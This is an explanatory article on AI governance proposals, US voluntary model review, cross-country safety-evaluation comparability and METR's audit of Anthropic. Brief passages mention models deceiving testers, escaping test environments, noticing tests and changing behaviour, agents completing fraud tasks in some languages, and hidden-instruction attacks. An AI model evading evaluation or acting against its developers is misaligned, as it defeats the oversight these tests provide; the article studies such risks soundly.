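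Belfield starts with national law. Companies would tell their government before they train a model above a certain size, explain how they protect it from thieves, report their large data centres, and share their test results. Governments could tighten each duty over time. Notification might turn into prior approval, like the approval that some dangerous biological experiments need, and regulators might gain the power to refuse a release. The international agency would then harmonise and monitor these national systems. Belfield's plan for the agency has five phases:

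1. Governments run the first frontier evaluations.
2. They develop the network of safety institutes.
3. They agree on safeguards through the AI summits.
4. The agency begins to monitor compliance with the safeguards.
5. Inspectors try out audits of data centres.

Governments have done the first two, in part. They have not completed the third, since the summits have produced declarations without shared risk limits.

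States would have an incentive to join because, under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, those without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced AI chips. A registry would give each chip a unique identity, and random audits would check that the chips were still where their owners claimed. Belfield thinks this is feasible because few companies make the necessary equipment. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 worldwide for each of the nuclear goods that exporting countries control.

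The plan works only if the most capable models keep needing enormous amounts of computing power. Several governments had adopted a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for extra scrutiny, about five times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. But suppose better algorithms each year halve the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. After three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations using an eighth as many, or 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and would not have to notify anyone. Belfield acknowledges that large improvements in algorithms, or ways of spreading training over many small sites, would make the proposals much less attractive.

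Belfield also expects that these institutions could take years or decades to build, although each step could be useful before the next.

| Proposal | Who joins | What the body checks | What happens to those who refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International AI Organization | States | Whether national regulators do their job | They lose trade with certified countries |
| Evaluation consortium | Developers and evaluators | Models, through accredited evaluators | Little, unless governments require membership |
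| International AI Agency | States | Compliance with safeguards, eventually including data centres | They lose access to advanced chips |

Both sanctions need the cooperation of countries that control the technology. The Netherlands signed the September call and is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines. But Nvidia and other leading chip designers are based in the United States, and an agreement on chips would be very weak without US cooperation.

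### American review before release

The United States has chosen a voluntary national system. Trump was due to sign an executive order on the subject on 21 May 2026, but cancelled the event because of concerns that the text could weaken America's technological edge. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters. He signed a version of the order without a ceremony on 2 June, O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*.

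The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a review. According to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the agencies must develop classified benchmarks for a model's hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government such a model for up to 30 days before its release. The order explicitly rules out a mandatory licence or preclearance.

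Officials showed a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials applied it the same way to competing companies.

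The review is also narrow, because a model could pass every test of its hacking abilities and still help someone make a biological weapon. A classified threshold is also of little use for a common evaluation framework, because an institute in Canada or Japan cannot compare its results with a limit it isn't allowed to see. American officials could share the threshold privately with close allies, but most countries would still have to trust the result without being able to check it.

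Such testing is not entirely voluntary, since companies that have seen a competitor lose access to its customers may well agree to a review to avoid the same outcome. In June, the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market by subjecting them to export controls, then worked with the company to improve their security before they became available. It also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Forlini thinks officials now want to formalise such arrangements.

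Defenders of the American approach can take this as evidence that a government doesn't need a treaty to stop a dangerous model. It also worries some people who dislike regulation. Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction, but feared that the NSA's director could use such broad discretion to punish companies in dispute with the government, such as Anthropic. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this risk, but would also make the system look more like the regulation the White House says it wants to avoid.

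### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers its signatories' own controls. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Later White House statements list SpaceX, another Musk company, instead of xAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page pact with four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by the board.

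Trump called the accord "morally binding", which in practice means no court can enforce it. Its text mentions possible future "laws or regulations", and the signatories interpreted the accord differently. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

The accord had no deadlines at first. The administration's AI task force formally adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported, and on 3 December it agreed dates with all six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

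| Date | What each company promised |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | An internal team that monitors model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | An external auditor under contract |
| 31 December 2026 | A public plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | If possible, a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

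The controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is a sensible priority after the break-in at Hugging Face.

These dates make the accord easier to check than most declarations. By New Year's Day, anyone will be able to ask Meta for the name of its auditor. But the companies promised to hire auditors, and the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The auditors may also start a month before the company has standards to audit against. The standards are internal, so six companies could pass audits that have little in common. One company might require staff to investigate every suspicious action by an agent within an hour while another allowed a week, and both could truthfully announce that they had met their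 own standard.

### Why keep testing national and voluntary?

Speed is probably the best argument for the American approach. Officials were reviewing models within weeks of the June order, and the six companies should have auditors three months after signing the accord. An international organisation would first need a treaty, then national laws, then trained assessors, and by Belfield's own estimate this could take decades. A framework that governments can change without ratification can also keep up with the technology. If models become able to break into networks in a new way in March, the NSA can add a test for it in April.

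Government reviewers can themselves cause delay, so the length of a review matters. If a developer releases a major model every three months, a 30-day review takes up about a third of the cycle. Some people in the industry had expected the order to allow a longer period. Each extra month gives an advantage to foreign competitors if they don't have to wait, and Trump's remark about China reflects this fear. On this view, a mandatory test could make the world less safe if it slowed careful American companies and let a developer outside the rules take the lead.

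National agencies can also use knowledge that they would never give to an international body. The NSA knows a great deal about how real attackers break into networks, and can use this to build secret tests. An international inspectorate would include officials from rival states, any of whom might report home about the models or about weaknesses in a data centre. Admitting them could add to the security problems that AI companies already have. Belfield notes that in 2024 no AI company met the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a company could probably protect itself against criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

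Others worry about the power that regulation gives to governments. In June the White House said that overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". A government that can block a model for being dangerous might also block one because of the political views in its output. An international body would add another layer of officials, whom voters in any one country could not remove.

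Finally, opponents of mandatory rules fear regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the rules meant to restrain them. Large developers know the technology best, so lawmakers ask them for advice, and they may recommend requirements that only large developers can afford. A million-dollar audit is a minor expense for OpenAI but could ruin a start-up. Supporters of binding rules answer that a high threshold would exempt small companies. Belfield expects compliance to be a small part of the cost of developing a frontier model. Supporters can also argue that companies already have this kind of control when they write their own standards and hire their own auditors.

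### Britain and China

Britain is somewhere between the two positions. Its AI Security Institute wants to contribute expertise to testing without mandating requirements, and the government said at the launch in 2023 that the institute would not be a regulator. A practical reason for this is that developers have given the institute early access to models although no law requires them to, and they might share less with a body that could fine them. But this approach makes the institute depend on their goodwill, and a developer with something to hide can refuse it access.

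British ministers nevertheless want more international agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham did not sign the September call, but said the same week that Britain would try to broker a global agreement on AI during its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. In November, Britain also promised to work more closely with Norway on AI security and international governance in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Norway's prime minister heads the list of signatories to the September call.

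The American government has been more hostile to global institutions. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. That position still allows technical cooperation, and CAISI continues to take part in NAAIMES.

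China has publicly been more supportive of an international body. At Bletchley in 2023, vice minister Wu Zhaohui called for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, Courthouse News reported. That autumn, in its Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese government supported discussions on creating an international AI institution within the United Nations and favoured a testing system based on risk levels. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the government suggested Shanghai for its headquarters.

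None of these statements commits China to letting foreigners test its companies' models. The proposed organisation was to help countries develop AI together, narrow the gap between rich and poor ones, and coordinate their rules and technical standards, which is different from inspecting data centres. China also did not sign the September call, although the call's third demand resembles its own support for a UN institution. Its officials may have objected to the other two demands, or to signing a text that others had written, but their public statements do not make the reason clear.

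### Those who want limits on development

Some critics think both sides put too much trust in testing. Even a perfect test reveals that a model is dangerous only after somebody has built it, and a model that can deceive its testers or break out of its test environment may cause harm during the test. These critics want governments to restrict what developers build.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose halting dangerous advances in AI while letting people keep using current, safe applications. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Their proposed coalition, led by the United States and China, would limit the size of training runs, ban some kinds of research, and track AI chips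 to verify that members comply.

The agreement would avoid some of the problems of testing, because inspectors can count chips without deciding whether a model has noticed that it is in a test. But it would need much more trust or much better verification than the other proposals. A country that cheats on a halt may gain a lead that the others can't close, whereas if it cheats on a testing agreement, the others learn less than they hoped.

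Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a campaign led by online creators with more than 300 million subscribers in total, makes a less detailed demand for a global slowdown through international agreements. The Center for AI Safety plans to deliver the statement's signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees ask only for the ability to slow down if it becomes necessary. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

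### Facts on which the two sides differ

Much of this dispute is about facts, and some of them will become clearer soon. Supporters of the accord expect companies to keep promises that no court can enforce, while the signatories of the Senate letter believe experience has already proved those supporters wrong. The deadlines of 31 December and 31 January will provide some evidence, but companies give up little by meeting them. A better test will come when an auditor advises a company to delay a valuable model and a competitor is about to release its own.

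They also disagree about how much a mandatory review would delay a model's release. If a competent team can test a model in 30 days while the developer prepares its release, the delay is small and the argument about China is much weaker. If good testing takes six months, or has to start again after each change to the model, even careful governments may hesitate to require it. The American reviews could help answer this question, but only if officials publish the findings and how long the reviews took.

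Whether China would accept checks is harder to find out. Opponents of a treaty assume that China would sign and then cheat, or would never sign. Supporters point out that China has stated an interest in a UN institution and that its officials have also expressed fear of losing control of AI. Diplomats could learn more by proposing a small exchange, such as one in which Chinese and Western institutes each test one of the other's models under agreed conditions. A refusal would be informative, especially if anyone could already download the models' weights.

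Even if China were willing to accept binding rules, it and the other parties would have to convince each other that they were complying. Belfield is optimistic about verification because frontier training has needed huge data centres and chips from very few suppliers. If developers can soon train equally dangerous models with much less computing power, inspectors will miss those models, and an international agency could give its members false confidence.

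The two sides also differ on how soon they expect the most dangerous models. If those models are ten years away, there is time to build an institution slowly, starting with the regulators of twenty willing countries. Someone who expects them within two years may prefer an imperfect American review that already exists, or may conclude that neither the institution nor the review will be ready and support a halt.

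## Whether test results can be compared across countries

If Chinese and Western institutes tested each other's models, each side would need to know how to interpret the other's scores. Shared audits, certified regulators and international thresholds also depend on countries being able to interpret each other's results. The best evidence on this comes from the three joint NAAIMES exercises that Adan and colleagues studied.

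| Exercise | Models | Tests | Languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024, pilot | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, multilingual ability | 14 in the multilingual test |
| February 2025, languages | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Up to 699 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to break safeguards | 10 |
| February 2025, cybersecurity | Mistral Large | 40 hacking tasks and a larger French set of questions | English, with Japanese and Korean translations |
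| July 2025, fraud and data leaks | Two unnamed models, acting as agents | 156 tasks | 9 |
| July 2025, cybersecurity | Two unnamed open models, acting as agents | 119 hacking tasks | Not compared |

The exercises were trials of methods and the models are now old, so the scores matter less than how much they shifted when the testers, the language or the scoring changed.

### Different testers, different scores

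In the pilot, American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B. One test was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but Singapore got 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

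The teams then exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They found that their programs allowed different lengths of reasoning and extracted the final answer from the text in different ways. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, almost the same as the American one. So institutes can get very similar results when each question has one right answer and they can see each other's code. If the two teams had published only their first scores, readers could not have known that software caused most of the gap.

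The three teams deliberately used different prompts for SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which a good model should notice that some questions have no answer in the passage. The British team gave basic instructions and got a score of 73.3 out of 100. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team spent longer on its prompt, gave detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and got 82.7. If governments had agreed to act on any model that scored above 80, only the American result would have triggered a response.

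Britain and the United States reported margins of error of less than half a point for these scores, although the scores were more than nine points apart. The margins were correct, but they didn't include the effect of choosing a different prompt.

Better prompts do not always matter this much. In the July cybersecurity tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office started from the same set-up and changed one setting at a time, with ten attempts at each task. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that neither changing the prompt nor removing a single tool significantly affected success. The agents usually found a way around a missing tool. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no extra successes.

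Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. When testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, one of the two models scored about 39% lower on average on one set of tasks. The other model's score barely changed, perhaps because its other settings already limited how random its output could be. (The report's closing summary swaps the two models.) South Korea found no significant effect of temperature on a third model in the fraud and data-leak tests. Testers therefore can't make one list of settings that are safe to ignore for every model.

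The choice of tasks had the largest effect on scores. With the standard prompt, the better model solved about 68% of the tasks in Intercode, a set of 79 hacking exercises, but only about 11% of those in Cybench, a harder set of 40. Two governments could test this model correctly and still publish "hacking scores" about 57 points apart if one used Intercode and the other used Cybench.

Some tasks were also faulty. The instructions for one Intercode task misnamed the file "encrypt.py" as "encrypt.txt", and this error directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of similar technical problems in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The agents could still have solved these tasks in other ways, but their scores may be too low.

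### Differences due to chance

Scores also vary by chance. In a hypothetical example, two institutes each write 200 tasks of the same kind and give them to the same agent. It completes 84 (42%) of the first institute's tasks and 100 (50%) of the second's.

The standard error of this eight-point difference is the square root of (0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 200) + (0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 200), or about 5 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −2 to 18 points. Because this interval includes zero, the results do not show a difference. They don't show that the two tests are equivalent either, since a true gap of 15 points would also be consistent with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of eight points, each institute would need about 600 tasks.

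The institutes can learn more from 200 tasks if they both use the same ones. Suppose they get the same two scores as before, and their results differ on 44 tasks, with 30 successes only at the second institute and 14 only at the first. The interval for the difference between their scores now runs from about 2 to 14 points, which excludes zero. The institutes then know that something about their set-ups differs, and they can look for it by comparing their transcripts of those 44 tasks.

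In July 2025, South Korean staff compared 239 graded results in English with results for the same tasks in Korean. The agents passed in English and failed in Korean 50 times, while the reverse happened 9 times. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The translation or stricter grading of the Korean results could still have contributed to it, as well as the agents' behaviour, although Korean staff had helped check the English grades.

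A single run can also mislead. On about half of the Intercode tasks, the two hacking agents succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Running ten attempts instead of five did little to reduce the uncertainty. But the institutes ran the fraud and data-leak tests only once for each model and language, so small differences between languages in those tests mean very little. With 156 tasks, a gap of two percentage points is about three tasks.

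### Translation and competence

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the February 2025 language tests, for which members newly translated more than 6,000 prompts. On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Both models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, but stayed within roughly 10 to 15 points of their English scores.

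Average scores in French and English were only about one point apart, but both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy questions and 8 to 10 points better in English at resisting hidden or conflicting instructions. In the Japanese institute's own tests, attacks using such instructions succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

Translation can change a question without anybody noticing. An English prompt asked a model to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for copying. A model that helped with the Malay request wasn't necessarily less safe. Differences in law can also change what a question tests. One prompt tested whether a model would help a user infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canadian staff, who graded the Cantonese answers, pointed out that the poem has been out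 of copyright in Canada since 2016.

Testers can adapt tasks to local conditions, as Singapore's staff did when they replaced M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile-money service, with Airtel Money in the Hindi version. This makes the test more realistic for Indian users, but a model may know more about one service than the other, so the Hindi and Kiswahili scores may not be fully comparable. Institutes often have to choose between identical questions and equally realistic ones.

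A model can also seem safe because it is incompetent. Some Telugu answers in February were too garbled to help a criminal, and annotators marked them harmless. In July, Canadian annotators found that when agents began a harmful task, they often finished it in English but only partly completed it in Farsi. The annotators expect the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

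The July pass rates combined safety and competence in another way, because an agent could pass by refusing a malicious request and fail by being unable to complete an innocent one. The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. France's institute found these overall rates extremely hard to interpret and recommended separate scores for each type of task. In Telugu, for example, the larger model failed about 14% of the data-leak tasks for technical reasons, compared with 1.3% in English. A regulator who saw only the overall pass rates might order stronger safeguards when the agent's main problem was faulty tools.

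### Automated scoring in different languages

Both language exercises compared automated scores with human judgement. In February, the two differed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Japanese had the highest rate at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0% and Mandarin at 10.6%.

In one set of 400 Japanese answers, people judged 81 unacceptable. The automated scorer flagged only 41 of these and no others, so it would have reported a failure rate of 10% instead of 20%. For the second model, it flagged 11 of the 30 answers that people judged unacceptable. Across languages, its most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

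Judging an agent is harder, because the scorer has to follow a series of actions as well as the final answer. In July, one scorer disagreed with people in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and a smaller one in 23–41%. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The chapters on individual languages give more detail:

| Language | Fraud, larger scorer | Fraud, smaller scorer | Data leaks, larger scorer | Data leaks, smaller scorer |
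| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 12% | 16% | 20% | 34% |
| French | 10% | 14% | 20% | 34% |
| Korean | 9% | 16% | 25% | 28% |
| Hindi | 27% | 44% | 25% | 52% |
| Kiswahili | 30% | 38% | 45% | 45% |
| Mandarin | 34% | 45% | 52% | 65% |

For Telugu, both scorers disagreed with human graders in 35–40% of cases. The Mandarin figures and some of the Hindi ones are higher than the overall ranges, probably because the main analysis excluded answers that human graders could not grade, while these chapters counted them. Even chapters of the same report are therefore not fully comparable. South Korea's chapter also gives the larger agent's English pass rate as 59.5%, while Canada's gives it as 57.1%.

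A scorer can judge the same behaviour differently in different languages. In one task written by Kenya's institute, the agent had to pose as a salesperson and give a customer a payment code. Human annotators found that both agents carried out the harmful request in English and in Telugu. The smaller scorer correctly failed the English version but passed the Telugu one.

Suppose an agent actually succeeds at 50% of the tasks in each of two languages. The scorer never counts a failure as a success, but it misses 5% of the successes in the first language and 20% in the second. The reported rates would be 47.5% (0.50 × 0.95) and 40% (0.50 × 0.80), a 7.5-point gap caused entirely by the scorer. If the institutes ran 10,000 tasks instead of 200, the confidence interval would be much narrower but would still centre on the wrong value.

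An institute that knows how often its scorer misses a success can correct the result. If the scorer misses 20% of successes and reports a success rate of 40%, dividing 40% by 0.80 gives the true rate of 50%. But the institute has to estimate the miss rate, which adds uncertainty. If people check 50 real successes and find that the scorer missed 10, the miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. The corrected success rate could then be anywhere from 45% to 60%, even before allowing for chance in the choice of tasks.

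Institutes also cannot calculate one correction for each language and reuse it, so they need to check each new test separately. Kiswahili was not among the six languages with more than 5% disagreement in February, but it was among the worst in July, when the models, tasks and scorers were different.

Test results that rely on automated scoring alone should be compared across countries with caution. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of a small open model with harmful requests in six languages. The model gave no unsafe replies to 75 prompts in English, but 35 unsafe replies to 375 prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Software did both the translation and the scoring, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. The test took about two hours on a consumer computer, so institutes with small budgets could repeat it.

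### Whether the tests predict real use

Two institutes could get identical scores for a model and both be wrong about what will happen when people use it. Tiedrich describes this evaluation gap in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, citing the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

Some of the reasons were visible in the July tests. To avoid causing harm, the institutes gave the agents imitation tools. One imitated the search function of GitHub, a website where programmers share code, but didn't accept some common search terms. Agents that used those terms failed, although they might have succeeded on the real website. Conditions also differ between countries, so a fraud test based on Kenyan mobile payments may predict crime in Nairobi quite well but be of very little use to officials in Ottawa.

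Leaked questions distort comparisons too. If a model has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions and would get half of the rest right, it will score 60% instead of 50%. The effect may differ between languages. An English benchmark may have been online for years while its Kiswahili translation is new, so a model could do better in English partly from memory. The institutes published their February prompts for others to use, so later models may have trained on the translations as well.

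Test results can make one model look more dangerous than another only because its testers had a larger budget for drawing out its capabilities. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* adds the problem that some models recognise a test and change their behaviour.

### Ways to make results more comparable

Shared software is probably the easiest improvement. After the pilot, members agreed on prompts for the February cybersecurity tests before testing began, which made the results faster to review, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Shared software prevents accidents like the one that lowered Singapore's maths score, but it also spreads errors. If every institute had used the Intercode task with the wrong file name, their results might have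 matched closely and all been too low. It helps if at least one team builds part of the test independently.

A blind repeat can catch some of these errors. A second institute reruns the test using the same tasks and written method, without seeing the first institute's score. If its result is very different, either the written method is incomplete or one of the teams made a mistake. Japan and Australia reran the February language tests to see whether a different computing environment mattered, but the report's main findings don't compare their results side by side. Repeats can also take a long time. The July hacking tests were so slow that the teams had time to try only two variations of the prompt and two of the tools.

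People who check automated scores should not see which model gave an answer or how the automated scorer judged it. Japan's institute noted that annotators could see both in February, which may have influenced them. In July, Singapore put the scorers' verdicts in a separate document. Annotators disagreed with the scorers much more often in July. The harder tasks are the obvious explanation, but the annotators' greater independence may have contributed.

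Human graders also disagree sometimes. Four Korean reviewers differed significantly on several of the February answers, and some changed their minds when they looked again. A French and an English annotator read similar explanations of how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection, but only the French annotator thought the explanation was detailed enough to act on. Several languages had only one or two annotators. An institute can at least measure how much its results depend on the grader by having two people grade the same sample separately.

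NAAIMES members already agree that evaluators should report uncertainty. Doing so would have prevented anyone from reading too much into the difference between 42% and 50% in the invented example, but it wouldn't have helped with the reading test, where the choice of prompt affected scores far more than chance did. In that case, the pilot's participants found it useful to report the spread of scores from several prompting methods. A result reported as "73 to 83, depending on the prompt" is more informative to a policymaker than "82.7, plus or minus 0.3".

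### What governments can use the results for

The evidence supports using joint tests to find problems. Another of the Kenyan tasks asked the agents to pose as staff of Safaricom, a phone company, and get a customer to reset a mobile-money PIN through a fake link. Both agents refused in English and complied in Telugu. A developer can act on this result without knowing whether the overall pass rate in Telugu is 25% or 35%, and any institute with access to the same models can check it.

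Joint tests help institutes compare methods. The pilot exposed a software problem that one institute might not have found alone, and the July tests showed how differently two scorers could judge the same agents. Institutes can also compare models they test together, though to a lesser extent. In July, the larger agent did better than the smaller one in all nine languages, so this ranking seems more reliable than either model's exact score.

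An international pass mark would require much more. Suppose governments agreed to block any agent that succeeded at more than 45% of a set of fraud tasks. The agent in the scoring example, with a true success rate of 50%, would score 47.5% in one language and 40% in the other. One country would block the agent and the other would allow it, although it was equally dangerous in both. Better prompts could change the score by several more points in either country. NAAIMES members warned against treating their February results as a sign that a system was safe to release.

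A pass mark might work for a narrow test with clear answers if institutes agreed on the tasks, the minimum effort and the scoring, and checked the scorer in every language. Nobody has yet shown that this is possible for agents carrying out long tasks in several languages.

Governments could start by agreeing to consult whenever one institute's result exceeds a set limit and another institute confirms it with fresh tasks, which would reduce the risk that the model had memorised the answers. Countries would not all need to get the same score. Weak prompting, broken tools and missed successes all make a dangerous ability look smaller than it is, so if a second institute can reproduce a high score, lower scores elsewhere are weak evidence of safety. Somebody would still need to test the model properly for a dangerous ability to be detected.

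## Whether auditors can see enough and stay independent

Outsiders who want to test an unreleased model, or to check what its developer has said about it, usually need the developer's permission. They could mostly only guess how much a company would show them until METR, an evaluator based in California, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic in 2026. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If models help to build better models, a developer may soon improve them faster than outsiders can check them.

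### METR at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR figures on each stage of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, analyses of how much AI helped its researchers, and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's list, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

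Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included other developers' models. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

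METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions freely and tell readers where a redaction mattered, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information. The redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow Anthropic down. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary.

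An official in Nairobi or Berlin deciding whether to believe that Anthropic's progress has doubled can test the released models and fit a trend to their scores. METR's chart also shows scores for internal models, but outsiders cannot rerun those tests or see the redacted evidence. The public evidence is weaker, and Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that there had been a single jump and otherwise no change in pace. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

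Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. If fast progress is dangerous, publishing instructions for speeding it up would increase the danger. But the same reason could be used to withhold details that are only valuable or embarrassing, and readers cannot tell which kind was redacted. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, so an independent arbitrator, which some researchers have proposed, would have considerably reduced its control over what was withheld.

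The access was still useful because it let METR compare two versions of Anthropic's risk report, which someone with only the public one could not have done. The public version, released in August, put the speed-up from AI at less than double. Brinsa reports that the version given to METR was less certain: its central estimate was just below double, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

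Redactions also seem to depend on the subject. Earlier in the year, METR ran a pilot on whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A competitor learns less from an account of a misbehaving agent than from one of how to train models faster.

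Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that outside access to AI companies produces useful results. A company can show its auditor only some of its records, and the auditor may then be allowed to publish only some of what they contain. More access helps with the first problem but not the second, which is the one that affects foreign governments most.

### What evaluation reports leave out

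Readers who can't check a conclusion themselves need to know who reached it and under what conditions. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) checked whether 20 reports on frontier systems, dating from 2023 to early 2025, gave this information. They scored only what each report disclosed, not how good the testing was.

| What the report disclosed | Reports, out of 20 |
| --- | --- |
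| The evaluators' expertise | 12 |
| Their background, such as their record of earlier evaluations | 3 |
| Their selection, conflicts of interest or contract terms | 3 |
| Their access to the model, computing resources or time | 7 |
| Conditions under which the findings would become obsolete | 0 |

Three of the 20 reports, all by developers, mentioned selection or conflicts, and they mostly described contracts with people hired to attempt the same tasks as the model. Seven reports were by outside evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and the British and American institutes. According to the study's scores, none of the seven disclosed anything about selection or conflicts. They may have had no conflicts to declare, but readers had no way to find out.

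The rules at the time did not call for much more. Staufer and colleagues also read 21 laws, standards and company policies. Eight called for evaluators to disclose matters such as selection and payment. Only two, the EU's rules and an international scientific report, called for disclosure of evaluators' access and resources.

The proposed remedy is an "audit card", a standard section listing who did the evaluation, what they tested and how, what access they had, who paid them and who reviewed the work. Evaluators have tried parts of this. The AEF-1 standard includes a checklist that covers access, and METR's November report was far more open about its terms than the reports in the sample. But a card adds work for small teams, and somebody still has to verify its contents. It also would not have removed Anthropic's redactions.

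### Payment, friends and future access

METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free computing time on the company's models, in the form of tokens, and used it mostly to analyse data. METR says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also provided access and tokens. Its critics therefore worry less about fees than about where its grants come from, whom its staff know, and what it would lose if a company stopped cooperating.

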